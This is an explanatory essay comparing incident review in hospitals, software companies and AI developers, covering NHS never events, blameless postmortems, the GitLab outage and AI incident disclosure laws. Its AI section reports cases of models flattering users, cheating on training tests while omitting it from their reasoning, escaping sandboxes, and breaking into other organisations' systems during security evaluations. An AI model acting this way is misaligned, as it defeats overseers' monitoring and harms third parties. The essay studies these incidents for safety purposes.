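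Hospitals used to have air and oxygen outlets side by side, with similar fittings, and staff sometimes connected patients to the wrong one. To create a strong barrier against this error, a national alert told hospitals to remove nearly all the air fittings. Misconnections fell from 50 in 2018–19 to eight in 2022–23, while events on the same list whose prevention depends on staff vigilance stayed roughly level. NHS England infers that removing the equipment made the difference and that listing an event does little by itself. The pattern supports this and also gives a reason to doubt that fines would have worked. A hospital can buy different fittings to avoid a fine, but no device on the market reliably stops a surgeon from operating on the wrong side.

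Those are also the most common events. Vibe 107.6's *Gloves left inside patients and accidental organ removal among 403 never mistakes* (2026) reports a Press Association count of 403 never events between April 2025 and March 2026, including 166 cases of wrong-site surgery. England records about 2.4 million patient safety incidents a year, so roughly one in 6,000 is a never event. Many never events cause no lasting harm.

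In 2024 NHS England asked whether to keep the list. Only 8 per cent of respondents thought the framework was effective, and 66 per cent said it was unfit for purpose, according to NHS England's *Never Events framework*. Only 52 of the 864 responses came from members of the public or patient safety partners, who represent patients, according to its *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework*. Most of the others came from people who work in health and social care, many of whom the list exposes to scrutiny. The law firm Clyde & Co takes the responses as a sign that the public does not find a blame culture helpful either, but they are weak evidence of that because so few came from the public.

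The most popular option, with 48 per cent support, was a new system that would no longer require events to be wholly preventable. One version would adopt the American standard of serious and largely preventable events, perhaps limited to ten types at a time, and might drop the word "never". NHS England announced the outcome in September 2025 and hoped to finish exploring alternatives within six months. It still used the old list for its 2026 data and had not announced a replacement.

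## Blameless postmortems in software engineering compared with healthcare

Many software companies go further to avoid blame than the NHS did when it dropped its fines for never events. After a website fails or loses data, they write a blameless postmortem, a review of causes and fixes that doesn't blame individuals. Engineers took the idea from medicine and aviation, but left out the parts of just culture that deal with recklessness and repeated rule-breaking.

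### From patient safety to web engineering

Richard Cook was an anaesthetist at the University of Chicago who also worked as a software engineer at the start and end of his career, according to an obituary by Adaptive Capacity Labs. In the late 1990s he wrote *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short essay on patient safety. Like James Reason, he traced accidents to combinations of small failures, and he concluded that looking for a single "root cause" is a mistake. People who know how a case ended also overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. He added that organisations are often deliberately vague about how much risk they will accept to save money or meet a target. Front-line staff then have to decide how much risk to take, and they get the blame if things go badly.

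John Allspaw, an engineer who had helped run the photo site Flickr, brought Cook's essay to his own field by making it a chapter, *How Complex Systems Fail* (Allspaw and Cook, 2010), in a book for web engineers. He wrote there that when he first read the essay, he was convinced Cook had meant it for web engineers.

By 2012 Allspaw was at Etsy, an online marketplace, and described its reviews in a post he later republished on the blog Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers who had contributed to an outage could explain what they did, saw and assumed without fear of punishment. Allspaw argued, as Lucian Leape had about hospitals, that people who expect punishment hide what others need to learn from.

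Allspaw called Etsy's approach a just culture and denied that it let engineers "off the hook", since they had to explain their mistakes and help to prevent new ones. But he described no step for deciding whether someone had been reckless, and he relied on front-line engineers to tell managers where acceptable conduct ended. It was therefore closer to a no-blame culture than to David Marx's scheme.

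Google spread blameless postmortems more widely with a 2016 book on site reliability engineering, its name for the work of keeping large online services running. The book's chapter *Postmortem Culture* credits healthcare and avionics with the idea, and tells reviewers to assume that everyone "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". James Reason's decision tree, by contrast, requires assessors to check this before they excuse anyone. Google also describes healthcare as an industry that treats every mistake as a chance to improve, but many NHS staff would disagree.

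### A deleted database at GitLab

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss their code. In January 2017, one of its engineers accidentally deleted most of its live database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) is a good example of how a review works.

Google advises teams to decide in advance which incidents require a postmortem. Common triggers are data loss, an outage that users notice, a slow recovery, and a fault that monitoring missed. GitLab's outage would have met all four criteria.

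The authors then reconstruct the timeline. GitLab's runs roughly as follows, in Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:20 | An engineer copies the live database to a test system for unrelated work. |
| 19:00 | The load on the database rises, partly because of spam. A background job is also deleting an employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse. |
| 23:00 | The standby copy of the database falls too far behind, so engineers have to rebuild it by hand. The copying tool hangs without a useful explanation. |
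| About 23:30 | An engineer tries to empty the standby's data folder but runs the command on the live server. He stops it after a second or two. |
| 18:00 the next day | Engineers finish restoring the site. |

Only about 4.5 of the 300 gigabytes survived, according to GitLab's first account. Staff found no daily backups, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing. It sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them. GitLab could also copy whole disks but had not switched this on for the database servers, because staff assumed the other backups were enough.

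The engineers restored the site from the 17:20 copy, which the engineer who later deleted the database had happened to make. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data instead of about six. Even so, GitLab permanently lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

GitLab's reviewers looked for the contributing causes using the Five Whys, a method of repeatedly asking why each thing happened. They found that nobody had regularly tested the backups because testing them was nobody's responsibility.

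### Rewriting a sentence that blames someone

An angry colleague might have written:

> The engineer carelessly deleted the live database because he didn't check which server he was on.

A blameless version could read:

> The engineer ran the deletion command on the live server, believing it was the standby. The command prompt did not clearly distinguish the two, and the instructions for rebuilding the standby were incomplete.

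The second version still records what the engineer did and that he was mistaken, but it drops the judgement of his character and adds two things GitLab could change. A vaguer sentence, such as "data loss occurred during maintenance", would also avoid blame, but readers would learn nothing from it.

### Action items, review and publication

GitLab listed 15 follow-up tasks, most with a public tracking number. They included making command prompts clearer, automating tests of the backups and assigning an owner for "data durability". In the published list, GitLab didn't name anyone as responsible for individual tasks, though it may have assigned them internally.

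*Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes stricter rules recommended at Google. Every action item should have an owner, a priority and a clear end point. "Investigate monitoring" is a poor item because nobody can tell when it is finished, whereas anyone can check whether there is an alert for error rates above 1 per cent. Three of GitLab's 15 action items begin with "Investigate".

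At Google, senior engineers check whether a draft postmortem gives the full impact, looks deeply enough for causes and proposes suitable fixes. The team then shares it as widely as possible inside the company, and sometimes with customers. GitLab streamed its recovery from an outage live on YouTube to as many as 5,000 viewers. It published its postmortem ten days after the outage, with a personal apology from the chief executive. The engineer had put his own name in the working notes, but GitLab said it would remove names in future because others might mind being identified.

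### Whether postmortems make software more reliable

Google says "with confidence" that its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but the chapter making this claim gives no figures. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in a later Google workbook, offers one example. A maintenance program treated an empty list of machines as an instruction to include all of them, and within minutes it erased the disks of a whole class of servers worldwide. A similar fault occurred three years later, but safeguards added after the first greatly reduced its speed and spread.

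This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards helped, but much weaker evidence for blamelessness, because a company that had fired the engineer could have added the same safeguards. To test blamelessness itself, researchers would need to compare blameless reviews with reviews that assign blame, and there seems to be no good study of this kind in software.

The survey evidence concerns culture more broadly. DORA, a research programme at Google, asks survey respondents how far they agree with six statements, such as that their team does not punish people who bring bad news, and averages the answers into a single score. DORA's *Generative organizational culture* reports that higher scores predict better software delivery and organisational performance. The surveys are large, with nearly 5,000 respondents in 2025 (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software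 Development Report*).

Even a large sample doesn't show whether a team's culture causes its success or results from it. People on a successful team may rate its culture generously, and a team with few failures has less to blame anyone for. DORA recommends postmortems as a way to build this kind of culture, but the score can't be used to test that advice because none of the six statements covers whether the team writes them.

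The statements come from the sociologist Ron Westrum, who studied safety in aviation and healthcare. In his scheme, the worst organisations respond to failure with scapegoating, bureaucratic ones with "justice", and the best with inquiry. Hospitals that adopt just culture try to provide both justice and inquiry, which Westrum treats as alternatives.

### Whether anyone does the follow-up work

The evidence on action items is better. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) examines 477 incident reports from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia and keeps most of its engineering records public. It follows 810 tasks that arose from the reports and compares them with 492 other tasks.

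| | Tasks after incidents | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 72.6% | 61.6% |
| Abandoned, including duplicates | 10.9% | 19.9% |
| Median time until closed | 68 days | 29 days |
| Time by which three-quarters of closed tasks had closed | 447 days | 133 days |

Engineers completed most of the work. The higher completion rate overstates the difference, because engineers more often closed the other tasks as duplicates or invalid. The delays are partly understandable, since some fixes needed long investigation, but engineers also forgot some tasks or put other work first. Except in emergencies, they did not finish higher-priority tasks sooner.

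The figures also leave out the action items most likely to be forgotten. About 30 per cent of the 1,362 action items had no link to a task or a proposed code change, so Pope and Sillito could not follow them. They also did not measure whether the finished work prevented outages. Wikimedia is unusually open, and a company that keeps its reports private might do worse.

Google's experience is similar. Lunney and colleagues call lack of follow-up the most common shortcoming in the thousands of postmortems Google has written. Among action items still open, the high-priority ones had been open almost as long as the trivial ones.

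Many organisations have no regular process for learning from failures. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with ten engineers at a national space research centre and five people at other organisations where failures can have serious consequences. Learning was mostly informal, and the same kinds of failure kept recurring. At the space centre, everyone relied on one experienced colleague to remember past problems. An interviewee in the car industry did not know whether anyone checked that action items were completed. These interviews suggest that having no system works badly, but they cannot show how much a blameless one would help.

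### People blame each other anyway

J. Paul Reed, who advises companies on postmortems, thinks truly blameless ones do not exist. In TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does*, he argues that people blame others, or themselves, to relieve discomfort. He would prefer teams to be "blame-aware", which means admitting the impulse to blame, letting people express it briefly and then returning to what happened. If an engineer says "I was stupid", for example, the person running the meeting could acknowledge the remark and then ask what made the mistake easy to make.

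Reed's evidence that humans are "hardwired" for blame is thin and rests mainly on a TED talk. His example of a company that could not understand why its postmortems stayed hostile is more persuasive. A senior vice president was holding weekly meetings at which managers had to explain outages and "take responsibility", so their teams used the postmortems to collect evidence against one another. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, has adopted Reed's argument in its guide *The Blameless Postmortem*.

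Chris Evans, who co-founded another such company, describes a politer version in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*. When executives demand that an outage never happen again, teams may engage in "blameless buck-passing", where each team tries to shift the fault elsewhere without accusing anyone.

### Reviews that change nothing

Allspaw himself became critical of how companies use postmortems, telling The Pragmatic Engineer that most reports are "written to be filed" and that teams confuse a list of fixes with learning. Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like discussing action items during incident reviews* (2024) argues that discussing action items takes time away from understanding how the system behaved. Honeycomb, a software company with about 35 engineers at the time, stopped tracking action items because most were jobs it would have done anyway.

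Lunney and colleagues take the opposite view. They think a company that leaves the items unfinished is accepting that the same outage can happen again. Honeycomb's approach may suit a small group whose members talk every day. In a large company, managers cannot easily check whether hundreds of people have learned something, but they can check whether someone has added an alert.

*Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes a team whose learning and planning were not enough to produce a fix. In 2018, engineers at a large technology company discussed over lunch why configuration changes kept causing outages. They designed a tool to prevent these outages, and one of them sent the proposal to management. Five years later, nobody had started work on it.

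### Silence about management decisions

That proposal needed money that only managers could provide. Postmortems can easily overlook such funding decisions, because logs record the command that caused an outage but not what was decided in a budget meeting.

GitLab's review partly avoids this problem. It reports that the company used slow disks for its test system to save money, and that copying the data back from them took about 18 hours. But it does not say who made that choice or whether they knew how it would affect a recovery. It also reports that nobody was responsible for testing the backups, but does not explain why managers had left the job unassigned. Cook's essay would have given the reviewers good reason to investigate further.

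Google's workbook gives a more troubling example, an imagined meeting in which a vice president says that someone must have known a change was a bad idea, and asks, "why didn't you listen to that person?" Google treats this as a lapse into blame and suggests asking instead whether there were warning signs "we" could have heeded, and why "we" might have dismissed them.

The milder wording may help a junior engineer answer honestly. But if a manager dismissed the warning, "we" hides who had the power to act on it. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, a review written this way could have recorded that the paediatricians' warnings went unheeded but omitted that executives had rejected them. A postmortem could instead identify the decision, the role of the person who made it and what that person knew, and leave any judgement of their conduct to someone else.

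### Why blamelessness costs software companies less

| | Software companies | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Usually customers, who lose time, money or data | Patients |
| Can anyone reverse the damage? | Often, by undoing a change or restoring a backup | Often not |
| Quality of logs | Detailed automatic records of changes and commands | Mostly staff notes and recollections, with some electronic records |
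| Professional licensing | Engineers usually need no licence | Doctors and nurses need one and can lose it |
| Outside investigators | Rare for an ordinary outage | Regulators, national safety investigators, coroners and sometimes police |
| Duty to tell those harmed | Depends on contracts, the industry and data-protection law | A legal duty of candour in England; many American disclosure programmes are voluntary |
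| Repeated violations | Outside the postmortem, so left to ordinary management | Coaching, peer messages and sanctions, though hospitals apply them unevenly |

The most important difference is probably that software failures usually do less harm. Google describes an engineer whose software release took down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. Colleagues gave him two small bonuses for his quick reaction, and thousands of staff applauded him at a company meeting. A nurse who quickly reports a fatal injection may deserve just as much credit for her honesty, but her hospital could hardly applaud her in front of the patient's family. However, some software failures can also endanger patients, like the one that delayed Jack Adcock's blood results.

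Good logs also help. Allspaw notes that engineers can often trace events to the millisecond, whereas recording an operation requires cameras, microphones and everyone's permission. GitLab could have found the deletion command without a confession, and needed the engineer mainly to explain that he thought he was on the other server. A hospital may depend on a nurse for both the facts and the explanation, so it loses more if she stays silent.

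A software company also controls most of what happens to its engineers, so it can keep a promise not to punish them. Vanderbilt could not have guaranteed RaDonda Vaught the same, because the nursing board and the prosecutor made their own decisions. The absence of licensing and routine outside investigation makes blamelessness easier for software companies to offer, but it also leaves customers relying largely on the company's own account of what went wrong.

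Finally, software companies can make many rules hard to break. After the disk erasures, Google's engineers proposed blocking any single operation from affecting too many groups of servers. With that block in place, an engineer has little chance to break such a rule repeatedly. Hospitals can sometimes do the same, as they did by removing air outlets, but they cannot lock a doctor out of a patient's room until she cleans her hands.

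Companies still have some rules they cannot enforce automatically, and a blameless postmortem is a poor way to deal with someone who keeps ignoring them. Google advises against stigmatising people or teams that produce many postmortems. This is fair to engineers who run the most fragile systems, and it encourages them to report problems. But if each review assumes good intentions and nobody compares the reviews, a manager could read five without noticing that the same engineer had skipped the same check every time.

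## How AI companies review and report their own incidents

Some incidents at AI companies are ordinary software faults, and the companies write them up much as GitLab did. In others, a model may run exactly as its engineers set it up and still flatter people or break into another company's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published accounts of their own incidents, and Google has described a training run in which a model increasingly cheated without mentioning it. These accounts contain what each company chose to make public, which may be much less than its staff recorded internally.

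### A ChatGPT update that flattered users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday.

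OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like those that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

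Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. No formal test measured sycophancy, but the tests OpenAI did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI disclosed more about its decision than GitLab did about its managers' decisions, since readers can see what evidence OpenAI had on each side. But OpenAI names the decision-maker only as "we", and does not disclose the role of the person who approved the release or whether any tester asked for a delay. Its main promise fits the failure well. It said it would block a release over a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It also promised to test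 for sycophancy and to announce even small updates, which it had not done this time.

Willison (2025), a software developer, had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

### Worse answers from Claude

In August and early September 2025, three unrelated bugs made Anthropic's model, Claude, give worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem. One bug misdirected requests, affecting 16 per cent of those sent to one version of Claude in the worst hour. Another, a faulty server setting, corrupted some answers. The third, a hidden fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips, affected another version for almost two weeks.

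Anthropic had already posted notices for users in *Model output quality* (2025). The first is dated 9 September. By then, engineers had fixed two of the bugs, one of which had begun on 5 August. The notice described the affected share of requests as "a small percentage". That may be accurate for the whole month, but customers who had trouble on the worst day learned much more from the postmortem published eight days after the notice.

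Anthropic promised more sensitive quality tests, run in more places, and better tools for investigating users' complaints without compromising their privacy. One programmer quoted by InfoQ objected that there seemed to be no small automated tests of the faulty code. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, asked whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the trouble. Using three kinds was a management decision, and a postmortem that starts with the first bug can easily leave that decision out.

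### Grok's unauthorised instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about a baseball player's salary. Many of the replies were deleted within hours, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

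xAI then announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives along with each question. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that the change had got round its review process, and promised extra checks on employees. It also began publishing Grok's prompts, as VentureBeat reported. Outsiders can read these, though they cannot easily confirm that the published text is the one in use.

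This account is the furthest from a blameless postmortem of those described here, because it attributes the incident to someone breaking a rule. It is also the least informative. xAI did not identify the person's role or motive, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. An assessor using James Reason's decision tree would ask whether the review process was workable and whether other employees bypassed it too. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. If an unauthorised change could reach the public twice in about three months, xAI's controls were weak, however culpable the people who made the changes were.

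### A penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies read it to check for cheating. A model might write that it will pass an automated test without solving the problem. If training penalises such remarks, the model may learn to omit them and keep cheating.

Google estimated the size of this effect from an earlier training run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the company's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If cheating rose in line with the signs of it, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

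Google also looked at a comparable run without the penalty, in which the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This comparison is better evidence of cause than most postmortems contain. The passage Cheng quotes describes the effect of the penalty, but not why the run had one or who decided on it.

Anthropic has disclosed doing something similar by accident, in models that it did release. The online post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 per cent of written reasoning to the scoring system. It affected three models, one of which had already been affected by a smaller error of the same kind. The post argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing the earlier error, which seems fair if there was time to do so. Excusing engineers for an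 error is much easier to defend when the company then makes the same error hard to repeat.

### Models that broke into other companies' systems

The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with some safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through an internal service for downloading software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

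OpenAI's technical report on the incident is unusually open about missed warnings. In May, models began using the download service to leave messages for one another. Around the end of that month, an internal team noticed some of this activity and saw a model reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that models had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The models were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

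The report states that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the message board's existence or significance. Responders had known about it for more than a week. As at the Countess of Chester, the people with authority seem to have received a weaker warning than the people who first investigated.

OpenAI identifies the on-call staff by role and reports their advice, which is much more useful than writing "we" and exposes no individual to public anger. But it doesn't give their reasons, so outsiders cannot apply the substitution test by judging whether other competent responders would have given the same advice. It also doesn't identify who allowed the tests to resume. OpenAI has promised rules on which warning signs staff must escalate, and on who may pause a run, isolate systems or approve a restart. It was still conducting a separate review of its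 response to the early signals.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July. The Record pointed out that Hugging Face described a materially different attack, which began with a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later technical report also describes such a dataset. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing for details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI promised a full report the next day.

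After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own security tests. It announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A partner had built the tests, and a faulty setting had left them connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they were not. In one case, Claude uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

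Anthropic later corrected this account in two ways. While gathering records for an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff found a batch that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It also withdrew its view that the incidents were closer to operational failures. It had based that view partly on Claude's written statements that the targets were simulated, but further experiments suggested that the models had discounted strong evidence that the targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. If Anthropic had closed its inquiry in July, its published total would have been wrong and its explanation misleading.

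### Outside checks and who was told

| Incident | Outside check described | Who heard about it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | None | The public, in two posts |
| Claude's three bugs | None | Users, on a status page, then the public |
| Grok's prompt | None, but outsiders can read the published prompts | The public, after more than a day |
| Penalty on Gemini's reasoning | None for this training run | The public; no product was affected |
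| Break-in at Hugging Face | CrowdStrike, a security firm, and two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research | Hugging Face, owners of other affected services and the public |
| Claude's four break-ins | METR | All affected parties and the public |

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on external safety testing, but these concern what the finished model can do.

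Outsiders reviewed only the two cases where other organisations were the victims, and the companies chose the reviewers and agreed the terms. METR's contract with Anthropic gives it wide access to records and allows employees to share confidential information. But METR's access depends on its contracts, whereas England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has legal powers and does not need a hospital's permission.

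### Whether these companies use blameless review

Of the four companies, only Google has a documented policy of blameless postmortems, which comes from the engineers who keep its online services running. It is unknown whether Google applies the policy to mistakes in training AI models. It is also unknown whether OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI protects staff from discipline after an incident. Their public accounts of incidents don't name employees, but a company could omit names on legal advice or to protect employees' privacy and still dismiss someone.

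### Incidents that companies must report by law

The companies published most of these accounts voluntarily. In December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act were in force, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three deal mainly with the most powerful models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count | Deaths or injuries from stolen or altered models or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Largely the same as California, after amendments | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
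| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 | The office's annual report | No routine publication of reports |
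| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the incidents described above would fall far below those thresholds. The European definition is broader and could cover a flattering chatbot if its answers seriously harmed someone's health.

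The European code of practice is voluntary, but all four companies have signed its chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within 15. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaching the AI Act itself, rather than the code. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

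The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case under California law. Nobody died or was injured, so the most relevant category of incident is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but not attacks on its own network or on another company, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

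The deadline is uncertain too, because it depends on when the company discovered the incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after linking its models to it, well within California's 15-day limit. If the 27 June alert had counted as discovery, the deadline would have been 12 July, when the models were still inside Hugging Face's systems. A company can therefore report late because its responders did not recognise a warning, without anyone deciding to conceal the incident. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to learn whether OpenAI filed one.

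Unlike England's duty of candour, none of the three laws includes a general requirement to tell the people affected. Contracts and data-protection law may require it in particular cases.

### Protection for employees who raise concerns

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and brief directors every quarter. That goes further than Britain's whistleblowing law, which does not require employers to investigate concerns.

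SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. The testers who thought ChatGPT seemed off would probably not have been protected, even if the law had been in force, because it does not count flattery as a catastrophic risk. It also would not cover an outside contractor who noticed that a test was connected to the internet. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees and independent contractors who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial danger to public health or safety.

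Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblowing directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. But it protects reports of unlawful conduct, and an engineer who sees a dangerous decision may not know whether it breaks the law.

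## Which healthcare measures would work in AI companies

Several researchers want AI developers to copy the safety culture of healthcare and aviation. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends Sidney Dekker's version of just culture, in which staff feel safe reporting problems to the people who could fix them. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write that highly reliable organisations investigate failures to improve the system and don't treat blame as the main remedy. For the term "no blame" they cite a 2009 article by Wachter and Pronovost, which argued for penalising clinicians who repeatedly broke safety rules. An AI company that adopted "no blame" without such penalties would be adopting the policy Wachter and Pronovost wanted to correct.

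Nobody seems to have tested healthcare's measures in an AI company, so we can only infer which ones would work there from what each needed to succeed in hospitals.

| Healthcare measure | What it needs | Does an AI company have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting honest errors from culpable conduct | Settled rules, and colleagues whose practice is a fair standard | Partly |
| Sanctions for repeated violations | Rules that clearly prevent harm, and conduct that others can observe repeatedly | The conduct, but often not the evidence for the rules |
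| Peer messages | Enough reports to show a pattern, and peers with standing | For engineers, but probably not for executives |
| Protected safety investigations | A law that keeps statements away from employers and courts | No |
| Barring managers | An outside body that can exclude people | No |
| Disclosure and compensation | Victims whom the company can identify | Sometimes |
| Financial penalties | A payer, and events that everyone counts in the same way | Regulators can impose some fines, but there is no equivalent of Medicare |

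### Rules, records and peers

James Reason's decision tree compares a person's conduct with a rule and with what colleagues would have done. AI companies have rules for testing their most powerful models, but most of these rules are new and the companies wrote many of them themselves. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that when a field has no mature standard, common practice becomes the standard.

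Their main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 and killed seven astronauts. Engineers had found erosion in the seals of the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The managers who approved the launch might well have passed the substitution test, since their colleagues had come to accept the same damage. An AI company could partly avoid this problem by judging people's actions against its published safety commitments instead of their team's habits.

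AI companies would find it easier than hospitals to administer sanctions for repeated violations, because computers record whether a team ran a test and nobody has to watch the staff to find out. Computers are less likely to record why a team skipped a test. Kroll and colleagues note that software tools automatically save every version of the code, while engineers document their decisions haphazardly if at all.

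Repeatedly skipped tests can be a warning sign even across a few releases. Suppose a careful team lead has a good reason to skip a test one time in 20. If these reasons arise independently, the chance of three or more skips in six releases is about 0.2 per cent. But a shortage of computers could cause every skip, so the pattern is a reason to ask questions and doesn't show who is at fault.

AI companies have more trouble meeting Wachter and Pronovost's condition that strong evidence should support the rule. Kroll and colleagues warn that developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety, when the scores measure only how a model did on that benchmark. A required test may later turn out to be useless or even harmful, as tight control of blood glucose did. A company therefore has better grounds for penalising someone who secretly skips a test than someone who openly argues that it is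 the wrong test.

Peer messages could work among engineers. If engineers reported one another as often as Vanderbilt's staff reported physicians, a group of 100 would receive about 25 reports in three years, and two or three people would receive three or more each. That is enough to justify some private conversations. But there seems to be no shared database for comparing a company's engineers with those elsewhere, as Vanderbilt does with physicians. It is also unclear which peer would deliver such a message to an executive who sets everyone's budget.

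Companies also vary widely in how firmly they promise to protect people who speak up, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the published safety policies of 12 developers. Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. These scores rate documents, so they are weak evidence of what happens when an engineer objects to a launch.

### Protection for people who report

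The aviation reporting scheme that Lucian Leape admired in 1994 is still the usual model for AI. In *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes using the scheme himself. Another radio call drowned out part of an instruction, and he briefly flew into airspace that a controller had told him to avoid. He reported himself to NASA, which runs the scheme and cannot punish pilots. Because he reported promptly, he received limited immunity for an inadvertent violation.

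European law goes further by making some aviation reports compulsory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites this law as evidence that people can be required to report without being punished for what they report, and suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI Act. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the scholar Chatzipanagiotis also wants to separate AI incident reports from liability and to create independent investigators.

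Limited evidence suggests that such protection matters outside aviation. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) compares interviews with 15 laboratory workers, whose safety rules do not include just culture, and five aviation workers, whose rules do. The laboratory workers were extremely reluctant to report incidents. The study cannot show that the rules made the difference, because the sample is small and the two industries differ in many other ways.

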